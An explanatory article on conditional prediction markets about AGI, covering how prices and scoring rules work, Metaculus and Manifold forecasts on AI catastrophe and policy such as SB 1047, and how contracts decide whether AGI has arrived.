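# Conditional prediction markets on AGI, its risks and AI policy

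## What is a prediction market contract conditional on AGI?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Such contracts have covered elections, wars, film revenues and economic statistics, and their prices serve as rough estimates of how likely the events are. A conditional contract adds a second event, the condition. If the condition isn't met, the market cancels the trades and returns the stakes. When the condition is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, traders can bet on the chance of a catastrophe assuming that such a system exists. The term "AGI" is too vague to settle a bet, so each contract needs its own exact test of whether AGI has arrived.

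People were interested in pricing linked events before there were any markets on AI. The University of Iowa has run election markets since 1988, and in 2003 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, planned a Policy Analysis Market on geopolitical risks. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) reports that traders could have bet on combinations of events, perhaps an economic one together with a political one, and that DARPA hoped to learn how people saw the connections between events. Critics attacked the plan as "terrorism futures" and DARPA dropped it.

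### Reading a price as a probability

An ordinary contract might pay $1 if somebody builds AGI by 2030 and nothing otherwise. If it trades at $0.40, a trader who puts the chance at 50% expects to receive 50 cents on average, so buying looks profitable. A trader who puts the chance at 30% does better by selling, or by buying the matching "No" contract, which pays $1 if nobody builds AGI by 2030. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so the price reflects what the participants know. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes the price as approximating a running consensus forecast, which here is 40%.

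Prediction markets have a decent record on ordinary questions. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that, over four US presidential elections, Iowa Electronic Markets prices in the last week missed the parties' vote shares by an average of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for the final Gallup poll.

Still, reading a price as a probability requires assumptions, including risk neutrality, which means that traders care only about their average gain. Wolfers and Zitzewitz think this is reasonable for small stakes, but they add that price and probability can differ when the event itself changes how much an extra dollar is worth to the trader. An AI catastrophe would have this effect.

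It is also unclear whose probability the price represents when traders hold different beliefs. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that the price then only partly identifies what they believe. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* replies that for a broad class of models, the price is usually close to the traders' mean belief, though not necessarily equal to it.

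Fees cause a smaller distortion. Whelan shows in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* that fees on winnings make prices differ from probabilities in a model where the two would otherwise be equal. If a platform took 10% of each winner's profit, for example, a buyer who believed the chance was 50% could pay at most about 47 cents without expecting a loss.

A more serious problem for questions about catastrophe is that bettors tend to overpay for long shots. In July 2003, the betting exchange Tradesports quoted 5 to 8 cents for a contract that paid $1 if the S&P 500 share index ended the year below 600. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated from the much larger options market in Chicago that the contract was worth about 1 cent. A price of a few cents on an unlikely event is therefore weak evidence that its probability is a few per cent.

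### Real money, play money and forecasts without trading

Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money exchanges. On such exchanges, according to the broker Fidelity, participants trade with one another, and the operator collects a fee without taking a side. Manifold uses play money. Its users start with a balance of the site's own currency and try to increase it. Metaculus is a forecasting platform where participants submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site scores them once the outcome is known.

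Real-money markets are not obviously more accurate than play-money ones. Prices on the two can differ, since nobody can profit by buying on one and selling on the other. In August 2003, George W. Bush was a 67% favourite for re-election on real-money exchanges and an even bet on the play-money site NewsFutures. But Wolfers and Zitzewitz report a comparison over the 2003 American football season that found the two about equally accurate, possibly because people on a play-money site can only become rich, and so influential, by having been right before.

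Play-money markets also allow more unusual questions. One site had a contract on whether a scientific study would find astrology to be a statistically significant predictor of personality. This freedom is useful for a subject as hard to define as AGI, but it also permits vague wording.

On Metaculus, forecasters answer a conditional question with a pair of probabilities, one for the outcome if the condition holds and one for the outcome if it fails. These two cases are called branches. Metaculus posted about 60 such questions, one a week, in its *Conditional Cup*, a tournament that ran from October 2023 to the end of 2024, to give readers a clearer view of how events depend on each other.

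### Scoring rules and automated market makers

A forecasting platform has to reward people for reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The obvious method, a penalty equal to the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"), can reward misreporting instead. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% expects a penalty of 0.18 if she reports 10%, but only 0.10 if she reports zero.

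Squaring the distance fixes this. The expected penalty is now 0.09 for the honest report of 10%, 0.10 for a report of zero, and 0.25 for a report of 50%. A scoring rule is a formula like this that pays a forecaster based on the stated probability and the outcome. It is "proper" if reporting the true belief gives the best expected score. Brier proposed the squared version in 1950. Another proper rule, from 1952, pays *a* + *b* log(*r*), where *r* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and *a* and *b* are constants.

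Scoring rules work well with one forecaster, but twenty people asked the same question will give twenty numbers, and there is no good general method for merging them. Markets merge opinions automatically, but they need at least two people who want to trade the same contract at the same time. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposes a mechanism that works with a single forecaster and also merges the opinions of many. Anyone may change the current forecast by agreeing to pay the score of the old forecast and receive the score of the new one, so anyone who improves the forecast expects to gain.

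The device can also take the form of an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades against anyone. Suppose a sponsor opens a yes-or-no market at 50 cents under the logarithmic rule, with *b* set at $100. A trader who thinks the event is 60% likely buys about 40.5 "Yes" contracts for $22.3, each costing slightly more than the last, until the price reaches 60 cents. She gains $18.2 if the event happens and loses $22.3 if it does not. These amounts equal the change in her logarithmic score, which is 100 × ln(0.6/0.5) if the event happens and 100 × ln(0.4/0.5) if it does not.

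The sponsor can lose at most *b* times the logarithm of the number of outcomes, here about $69, however many people trade. A larger *b* makes the price harder to move but increases the possible loss, and Chen and Pennock call the choice of *b* more art than science.

### A contract that refunds the stake

Suppose a conditional contract costs $0.10 and pays $1 if an AI catastrophe occurs by 2040, but is void if nobody has built AGI by the end of 2030. If the contract is void, the market cancels it and refunds the purchase price. Manifold marks this result "N/A". A usable version would need to define AGI and catastrophe, but the payment rules are the same whatever the definitions.

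| What happens | Buyer receives | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030, catastrophe by 2040 | $1.00 | +$0.90 | −$0.90 |
| AGI by 2030, no catastrophe by 2040 | nothing | −$0.10 | +$0.10 |
| No AGI by 2030, whatever else happens | $0.10 back | 0 | 0 |

To find the fair price, write *a* for the chance of AGI by 2030, *c* for the chance of a catastrophe given that AGI arrives by then, and *p* for the price. The buyer wins 1 − *p* with probability *a* × *c*, loses *p* with probability *a* × (1 − *c*), and otherwise breaks even:

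expected gain = *a* × *c* × (1 − *p*) − *a* × (1 − *c*) × *p* = *a* × (*c* − *p*)

As long as *a* is above zero, this is zero only when *p* equals *c*. The fair price is therefore the probability of catastrophe given AGI, however likely AGI is. A trader who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 80% and another who puts it at 5% will both accept $0.10 as fair if they both think AGI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe.

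A trader's expected profit is still proportional to the chance they assign to AGI. If both traders thought the conditional risk was 15%, the first would expect to earn 4 cents on each contract bought at $0.10, and the second a quarter of a cent.

### The same probability from two ordinary contracts

The prices of two contracts can give the conditional probability without any refunds. Suppose one contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030 and trades at $0.40. A second pays $1 only if AGI arrives by 2030 and a catastrophe follows by 2040, and trades at $0.04. A conditional probability is the probability of both events divided by the probability of the condition, so the prices imply a probability of 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10 that a catastrophe follows by 2040 if AGI arrives by 2030.

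The Iowa market used this construction for the 2004 presidential election. Each contract paid one cent per percentage point of a party's share of the two-party vote if a named Democrat won the nomination, and nothing otherwise. On 29 January 2004, the contract on the Democratic vote with John Edwards as nominee cost $0.082, and the one on the Republican vote against him cost $0.066. The two shares add up to 100%, so the pair would pay $1 if Edwards won the nomination, and their combined price of $0.148 implied a 14.8% chance that he would. Dividing 0.082 by 0.148 gives his expected vote share if nominated, 55.4%. The same calculation for John Kerry, the favourite, gives 50.1%.

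The refundable contract's price should match the ratio because a trader can build the refundable contract from ordinary bets, using a recipe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. The trader buys the contract on AGI and catastrophe for $0.04, then buys a bet that pays $0.10 if AGI does not arrive. At a 60% chance of no AGI, that bet costs $0.06, so the package costs $0.10. It pays $0.10 without AGI, $1 with AGI and a catastrophe, and nothing with AGI alone, as in the table.

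If the refundable contract traded at $0.13 instead, a trader could sell it and buy a matching package, now with a 13-cent refund, for $0.118. This would guarantee a profit of 1.2 cents before fees and interest. Such trades pull the two prices together if someone finds them worthwhile.

Hanson's version replaces the refund with a swap. A trader who thinks the conditional risk is above 10% swaps a tenth of an AGI contract for one contract on AGI and catastrophe. If AGI doesn't arrive, both are worthless, so the swap is not a bet on whether AGI arrives. An automated market maker that handles such swaps should therefore not change the price of the AGI contract. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proved that with three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule has this property. In his example, a bet that it will rain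 on Tuesday if it rains on Monday should not change the forecast for Monday.

The ratio is unreliable when prices are low. Contracts on retail platforms generally trade between $0.01 and $0.99, according to Robinhood's *What are event contracts?*. If the contract on AGI by some early date traded at $0.05, the contract on both AGI and catastrophe could not go below $0.01, so the ratio could not fall below 20%, even if every trader thought the true probability of catastrophe given AGI was 2%. The refundable contract avoids this problem because its price is the conditional probability.

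### Conditional, conjunction and cause

In everyday speech, "the risk of catastrophe from AGI by 2030" could mean three things. It could mean the chance that both AGI and a catastrophe happen (the conjunction), which is 4% in the example. It could mean the chance of a catastrophe if AGI arrives (the conditional), which is 10%. Or it could mean what would happen if people set out to build AGI by 2030, or to prevent it (the causal question), which neither price measures.

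The probability of the conjunction can never exceed the conditional probability, and it also depends on how likely AGI is. If news of a technical advance raised the chance of AGI from 40% to 80% but taught nobody anything about its dangers, the conjunction would double from 4% to 8% while the conditional stayed at 10%. Conditional contracts on AGI are attractive mainly because they separate its risk from its likelihood. Somebody who gives AGI an 80% chance and thinks it carries a 5% risk puts the conjunction at 4%, as does somebody who gives AGI an 8% chance and thinks it carries a 50% risk. Their disagreement about the risk shows up only in their answers to the conditional question.

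Markets conditional on AI policy have a more practical purpose, which is to compare the futures that would follow from different choices. Hanson's examples are estimates of the chance of war if a certain candidate becomes president and of a patient's lifespan under a certain treatment, and he expects such estimates to offer fairly direct advice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) uses the term "decision market" for a set of conditional markets, one for each option, whose prices guide the choice. Under futarchy, which Hanson also proposed, voters would choose the goals and such markets would determine the policies.

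Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe how a comparison of this kind could have worked before the Iraq war. One contract would have paid the future price of oil if Saddam Hussein lost power within a year, and a second would have paid it if he stayed in power. Each would have refunded its buyers if its condition was not met. They interpret the difference between the two contracts' prices as the expected effect on oil prices of removing him.

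That reading infers cause from correlation, and the same paper warns against doing so too quickly. Edwards's 55.4% did not necessarily mean that Democrats would gain votes by nominating him. He trailed Kerry badly, and perhaps only a politician of extraordinary ability could have overtaken the favourite. If so, the futures where Edwards became the nominee were also the ones where he was an unusually strong candidate. His ability would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both the condition and the outcome.

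Markets on an AI licensing law could have the same difficulty. Suppose traders put the chance of an AI disaster at 12% if the law passes and 8% if it does not. Legislators might pass such a law only after an alarming accident, when the risk of disaster would already be higher. The 12% price could then exceed the 8% price even if the law lowered the risk in every case where it passed.

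## Which conditional questions about AGI have been asked, and what are the answers?

Almost all of the conditional questions about AGI are on Metaculus and Manifold, so hardly anyone has bet real money on the answers. Forecasts of the worst case differ widely between the two sites. In 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%, while a Manifold contract titled "Doom if AGI by 2040?" stood at 45%.

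### Five years after AGI

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* is a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI arrives. It opened on 22 July 2024 and runs until January 2036. The topics range from the share of people living in poverty to whether AGI has undermined nuclear deterrence.

The forecast for *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) was 2% in October 2025, with 142 forecasters, and 1% in 2026, with 168. On the other questions, forecasters assume that AGI has not caused extinction, unless otherwise stated. The forecast for economic growth is therefore conditional on both AGI arriving and people surviving it.

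That second assumption matters a great deal to anyone who expects a catastrophe. The person who announced the series, in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, put the chance of doom at around 60% but still thought the futures that avoid it were worth planning for. At that estimate, the growth forecast covers fewer than half of the futures that AGI could lead to.

Metaculus showed these forecasts in 2026. The range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

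| Five years after AGI | Median | Range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP growth per year | 7.41% | 3.38% to 11.6% | 35 |
| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7% | 17.7% to 55.6% | 28 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | 6.47% | 3.19% to 8.26% | 35 |
| US inequality (Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality) | 48.7 | 39.8 to 58.7 | 29 |
| Biological human population | 8.79 billion | 8.4 to 9.28 billion | 41 |
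| Deaths from infectious disease per 100,000 people | 70.7 | 40.9 to 103 | 14 |

Growth of 7.41% a year would make the world economy about 43% larger after five years, compared with 16% at the recent rate of about 3%. About 60% of American adults have had jobs in recent years, so the forecast employment ratio of 39.7% would mean that roughly a third of those jobs had gone. But the employment forecast comes from 28 people and its range is very wide. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.'s employment to population* (2024) had 23 forecasters, a median of 37.5% and a narrower range of 24.2% to 52.5%.

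More people have answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?*, which stood at 25% in July 2026, with 181 forecasters. The employment forecast came from a different group of people, and nobody has forecast the two outcomes together, so the two numbers don't amount to a prediction that a third of jobs will disappear and governments will mostly fail to replace the wages.

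Some of the smaller questions look noisy. The median forecast for world GDP per person was $25,700 among 18 forecasters when counting only biological humans, and $23,800 among 17 forecasters when counting digital humans as well. The two figures would be identical in a world without digital humans, and forecasters gave only a 4.5% chance that mind uploading will have happened by then, so the medians should probably be much closer together.

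About 1,900 people have forecast when the first general AI system will arrive, more than ten times as many as have answered the extinction question. The announcement of the series also warned that Metaculus forecasters have less of a track record on such long-term questions. It suggested deferring to the community forecast on short-term geopolitics, but examining the reasoning behind long-term forecasts before giving them much weight.

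### Other conditional questions on Metaculus

An earlier series, Metaculus' *AGI Outcomes* (2023), has 56 questions on what AGI will mean for humanity over the next century and offers no prize money. Some scattered questions also include a condition in their wording. In one, 357 forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after somebody builds a weak form of AGI, with a range from 8 months to almost 10 years. In another, forecasters gave an 87% chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it will be part of a government project.

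All of these questions have only one branch. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a third world war within five years of AGI at 8%, according to a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will the world remain "normal" through 2030, according to specified criteria?* (2024). That figure doesn't show whether the 60 people who answered think AGI makes a world war more likely, since they might have given 3%, 8% or 15% for a similar period without AGI.

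A conditional pair on Metaculus would supply the missing number, because forecasters give a probability both with and without the condition, though only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored. If the forecasters had put the chance of world war at 8% with AGI and 3% without it, that would show they thought the two were connected, though they might not think one would cause the other.

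Metaculus planned to name its "first champion of conditional forecasting" at the end of the 14-month Conditional Cup. A tournament of that length works best with conditions that are settled within months. It works badly for AGI, because forecasters might wait many years to find out which of their conditional forecasts will be scored.

### Doom and survival on Manifold

Manifold listed "Doom if AGI by 2040?" at 45% in April 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. AI systems advanced quickly over that year, so the most likely explanation for the identical prices is that hardly anyone was trading. Between the last two listings, the price of a related contract fell from 79% to 69%. That contract was on whether the next survey of AI experts would put the risk of an extremely bad outcome above 5%.

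The title doesn't specify what counts as doom or whether traders get their stakes back if nobody builds AGI. On Manifold, "if" in a title doesn't guarantee a refund. Manifold's *Aging cured by 2040 if AGI by 2030?* resolves "Yes" only if both events happen and "No" in every other case, so its price reflects the chance of both events, not the chance of a cure given AGI. A commenter pointed out the mistake, and the market's creator agreed and asked how to change the rules. The price was 19%, with 23 traders. If those traders gave AGI by 2030 a 50% chance, the price implied a 38% chance of a cure given AGI.

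Another Manifold market, *What will be true about AGI and longevity in 2040?*, gives an indirect check on the 45%. Its 42 traders put the chance that nobody will have developed AGI by 2040 at 24%, and the chance that somebody will have developed it and it "turns out unfriendly/unaligned" at 20%. Dividing 20 by the remaining 76 gives a 26% chance of unfriendly AGI if AGI arrives by 2040. That is much lower than 45%, even though unfriendly AGI sounds like a broader category than doom, since people might survive it.

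Manifold users have also bet on how dangerous AI researchers will think AI is once AGI exists. In *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI*, p(doom) means the probability of human extinction or something similarly bad. The 17 traders gave a 69% chance that the median will be above 10%, a 25% chance that it will be above 20% and an 8% chance that it will be above 50%.

Manifold's most elaborate conditional market is about AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The market, *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, gives a separate price for that outcome given each of eight earlier developments. The questions come from a Forecasting Research Institute study that looked for the early events that would be most informative about AI risk.

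| If this happens first | Price of the population falling below 5,000 |
|---|---|
| AI-caused "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 | 34% |
| No such disempowerment before 2030 | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years, 2023 to 2030 | 13% |
| It does not | 5% |
| Somebody shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 | 45% |
| Nobody does | 13% |
| An AI catastrophe before 2050 with an insufficient response | 66% |
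| An AI catastrophe before 2050 with a sufficient response | 4% |

Only two people had traded at these prices, for a total of 230 mana (Ṁ230), Manifold's play money. New users get Ṁ1,000 for free. The prices would be very informative if people had traded on them seriously.

The prices are also barely consistent with each other. The overall probability has to lie between the prices of any two conditions that cover every case. The revenue pair puts it between 5% and 13%, and the shutdown pair puts it between 13% and 45%, so it can only be about 13%. That would require certainty that revenue will keep doubling and that nobody will shut down a power-seeking system. The two traders probably hadn't compared the pairs.

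Other markets are conditional on human extinction. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* advertised several of his own, including one on how AI would kill everyone. The leading answer at the time was a gradual monopolisation of resources, with an engineered pandemic second. He had also just opened Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible for*, and noted that its probabilities were meaningless because it was still empty. It later attracted nine traders and Ṁ496, with Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 48% and Google DeepMind at 35%. The 13 prices added up to 365%. The title allows for several organisations, but the main rule picks the one most responsible. If only one can win, betting against every organisation on the list would have guaranteed a profit, though winnings might be worthless after human extinction.

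Because of this last problem, a commenter on Kendiukhov's post described many of these markets as "mana-weighted polls". *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* similarly describes Manifold's extinction markets as trading more like opinion polls.

Markets that assume human survival pay out only if people are alive to collect. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, for example, is void if humanity is extinct. Its 28 traders had bet Ṁ2,716, and they put "AI winter" at 33%, "benign superintelligence" at 27%, an effective international moratorium at 17% and other reasons at 23%.

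The labels are misleading, however. The creator decided that "benign superintelligence" would win if a superintelligence existed and the human species survived, even if the system was malign and had killed many people. "AI winter" would win if there was no superintelligence and no significant political restraint, even if superintelligence still seemed a realistic possibility. So the 33% isn't a forecast that AI progress will stall.

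### Markets conditional on AI laws

California's SB 1047 was the best-known AI safety bill to attract conditional markets. It would have put safety requirements on developers of very large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* resolved to "No" the same day.

The veto should have voided any contract conditional on SB 1047 becoming law. Traders in Manifold's *Assuming SB 1047 is passed, will the "compute threshold" of 10^26 flop* bet on whether legislators would raise the amount of training computation at which the law applied. The market had 36 traders and Ṁ5,551 in volume, and its rules called for a refund if the bill failed. But a void market stays open until somebody cancels it, and in December 2025, more than a year after the veto, this one was still open at 53%.

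Manifold's *If passed, will SB 1047 cover any Open Source model before 2029* was smaller, with six traders and Ṁ1,165, and stood at 45%. Neither market helped much in deciding whether the bill was a good idea, because traders were betting on the law's later wording and reach. The contract closest to that question, which appeared in Manifold's lists, was on whether an AI would cause $500 million in damage by the end of 2026 if SB 1047 became law. To compare the bill with the alternative, a legislator would also have needed an estimate of the probability of the same damage without the law.

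One market did cover both branches. Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?* combined the bill's fate with whether Meta would release its Llama 4 model as open source. In July 2025 its prices were:

| | Llama 4 open source | Llama 4 not open source |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 4% | 4% |
| SB 1047 does not become law | 71% | 21% |

Dividing within each row gives a 50% chance of an open release with the law and a 77% chance without it. The 50% comes from two leftover prices of 4% each, since ten months after the veto the prices still implied an 8% chance of the bill becoming law. Sixteen people had traded in this market. A policymaker worried about the bill's effect on open models would want a comparison like this, although the gap might not reflect an effect of the law.

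There seems to be no market on the danger from AI given a pause or a treaty. The survival market comes closest, but its 17% is the chance that a moratorium will be the reason for survival, given survival. A government considering a moratorium would want the chance of survival given a moratorium, which also depends on how likely moratoriums and survival are. Suppose the overall chance of survival is 90%, and a moratorium is the reason in 17% of the cases where people survive. The chance of surviving because of a moratorium is then about 15%. If an effective moratorium has a 16% chance of happening, people nearly always survive when there is one. If it has a 20% chance, they survive because of it only about three times in four.

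A few markets are conditional on AI's economic effects. Manifold's *Which UBI policy will be adopted after mass unemployment due to AI?* had "No UBI" at 71%, with 19 traders and Ṁ522. That looks compatible with Metaculus' 25% for a basic income after AGI, but the Manifold market's four options added up to 165%.

### Polymarket and Kalshi

The two large real-money exchanges have contracts on AGI and on AI laws, but neither seems to have listed one conditional on AGI or on an AI law by autumn 2026.

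On Kalshi, people can bet on when OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. In April 2026, the prices were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, which shows the contract inside a cryptocurrency wallet. Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* listed a similar Polymarket contract at 16% that month. These are bets on what a company will announce, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI exists.

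Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* records that 504 people had traded $78,000 on the Polymarket contract by June 2026. That is far more than any of the conditional markets attracted, and it was real money, but it is little for Polymarket. A contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company on 30 June had drawn $3.15 million, and one on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of the month had drawn $1.82 million.

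Contracts on AI laws have the same plain form. A Kalshi contract, shown in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, pays out if the US enacts a law restricting how companies build, train, use or trade products based on large language models. It stood at 32% in March 2026. In May, Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* listed a Polymarket contract at 23 cents, down seven cents in a day, with a volume of $151.51.

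Kalshi already has a contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2030. It could add one that paid only if the announcement came and, for example, US unemployment then passed 10%. Dividing the new contract's price by the existing one's would give a conditional price.

The exchanges have little commercial reason to add a conditional market on AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discussed questions worth answering about American intervention in Venezuela, such as whether nation-building there would work. Some had long horizons, some were conditional and some were hard to resolve. The blog argued that solutions to these problems exist, but that prediction market companies needn't bother with them while sports betting is so lucrative. Questions about the aftermath of AGI usually have all three problems.

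### Why 1% on one site and 45% on the other?

Part of the gap comes from the different time limits. The Metaculus forecasts cover only the five years after AGI, whereas the "2040" in Manifold's title most naturally refers to AGI, with doom possible at any time afterwards. But a longer period doesn't raise Metaculus' numbers very much. In October 2025 its forecasters gave a 2% chance that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. On a separate question, which assumes that an AI catastrophe wipes out humanity before 2300, their median date for the last death was February 2046, and they gave a 25% chance that it would come before May 2033. If AGI arrives around the end of 2030, the median Metaculus forecast in 2026, a five-year window would include between a quarter and a half of the probability of extinction. Removing the time limit would then raise the 1% to perhaps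 2% to 4%.

The meaning of "doom" could account for more of the gap. It often includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI systems, which a forecaster could think much more likely than extinction. But different wording can't be the whole explanation, because the two sites disagree even when the wording is the same. On Metaculus, 76 forecasters put the answer to the population question at 2%. Manifold's market with eight conditions breaks down the same question, and its prices imply about 13%. So the gap shrinks from a factor of 45 to about six when the outcome and deadline match, and even that may be an accident, since the 13% comes from two people.

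Who takes part must matter as well. The person who announced the Metaculus series estimated 60% when the community estimated 1% or 2%, so individuals differ by more than the two sites do. A small market that happened to attract a few people like that would have a high price. Outliers also tend to move a market price more than a Metaculus forecast, because Metaculus reports a median, which ignores how extreme they are, while a market price is usually closer to an average. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 60%, the median is 1% and the average is 6.9%.

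Incentives make both numbers less trustworthy. A Metaculus forecaster who says 1% will score well if humanity survives, and no one will be left to score the forecast if it doesn't. On Manifold, people who bet on extinction can't use their winnings if they're right, which should push the price down, so 45% is surprisingly high. But traders also have little reason to correct a price that is too high. Scrooge McDuck noted that those who bet against doom have to wait a long time and can get better annual returns elsewhere. Someone who bought "No" at 55% in 2026 and collected in 2040 would earn a little over 4% a year in play money. With so little to gain, a few people's early guess could easily have stayed at 45% for a year.

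## How is it settled that AGI has arrived?

Two people who disagree about the risk of doom "given AGI" may be picturing different systems. But a conditional contract needs a way to settle whether AGI has arrived, because that determines whether the bets stand or the stakes go back to the traders. There is no agreed test for AGI, so contract writers have relied on lists of tests, company announcements, expert opinion and the judgement of whoever created the market.

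### Two lists of tests

Metaculus has two main questions about when AGI will arrive, and both require a single system to pass four tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets the lower bar. An early version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, simply used the term AGI. The other question sets a higher bar for the "first general AI system", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses its rules.

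| | Weakly general AI (early wording) | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a large set of exam-style questions |
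| Problem-solving | A 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from instructions, using robotic hardware |

In a Turing test, judges hold conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. In the adversarial version, they ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine. The system must also be unified, so combining four specialised programs is not enough. It must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example.

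In late October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. Forecasters also gave a 25% probability that weakly general AI had arrived before 23 September 2026. Some may not have updated their forecasts, but a past date can still turn out to be right, because the question's answer is the day somebody first publicly described the successful system, even if the system is judged later.

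"Given AGI by the end of 2030" therefore covers different futures under the two definitions, mainly because only one requires a robot. Software that could do most office work might count as weakly general AI even if it couldn't build a model car.

Suppose forecasters give a 50% chance that general AI will exist by the end of 2030, and a 30% chance that only weakly general AI will. They put the risk of catastrophe at 12% if general AI exists and 4% if only weakly general AI does. If every general system would also pass the weaker tests, the same beliefs imply a 12% risk given general AI and a 9% risk given at least weakly general AI.

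A list of tests is also less objective than it looks. The limit of ten SAT exams is hard to verify for a model trained on a large part of the internet, and probably only its developer could check. Both questions can also be settled by a confident, credible statement from the developer that its system meets the criteria, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

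Manifold's *AGI When?*, which has about 1,100 traders, uses only a high-quality adversarial Turing test. Its rules give two possible versions of the test but don't specify which one applies. In May 2026, the market's expected year for AGI was 2046. The Manifold market that copies Metaculus' four tests has shown an expected year of 2036. The two forecasts seem inconsistent, because the second market requires a similar Turing test and three other tests, so its expected year should be no earlier.

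### Announcements, experts and personal judgement

A company's announcement that it has achieved AGI is easier to check. Solflare lists OpenAI as the only source for settling Kalshi's contract on OpenAI. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows a Kalshi contract with more detailed rules, under which a company must officially and explicitly state that it has achieved AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" don't count. In June 2026, traders gave a 71% chance of such an announcement before 2030. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away could still buy at that price if they expect a company to claim it early.

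Polymarket's version depends on a consensus of several sources and has no rule for settling disagreements between them, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on disputes. Astral Codex Ten explains that they have a reason to vote honestly, because the currency loses value if people stop trusting the results. According to the blog, this works most of the time, though apparently simple questions sometimes lead to long disputes.

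Markets that rely on expert opinion need a way to choose the experts. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had 268 traders and required "industry experts" to agree that Metaculus' weaker standard had been met. The rules didn't specify which experts or how many had to agree. One commenter refused to bet because he considered industry experts biased.

On Manifold, the creator of a market can also settle it by personal judgement. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves "No" if its creator feels comfortable calling the system that passes Metaculus' test AGI, and "Yes" if the label seems absurd. As a rough guide, he will consider whether anything other than scale and resources prevents the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war. The seven traders gave a 76% chance that Metaculus' test is too weak. Personal judgement can account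 for things a list of tests would miss, but traders have to predict one person's opinion as well as the technology.

### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how far these methods can diverge. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to around this time, and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he replied that for him personally, it had (ynet, *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*). A few days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

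The evidence was mixed. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that let it keep its reasoning between moves. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, did not consider the result proof of AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound. The AI researcher Gary Marcus criticised both Brockman and Huang. He wanted a clear definition of AGI and convincing evidence that Astra met it, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*.

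Astra's launch didn't settle either Metaculus question, and both were still open in late October. The headline results came from benchmarks for puzzles, advanced mathematics, hacking and computer use, and neither question's criteria include any of those benchmarks. Brockman's remark doesn't settle them either, because a developer's statement counts only if it covers the listed criteria.

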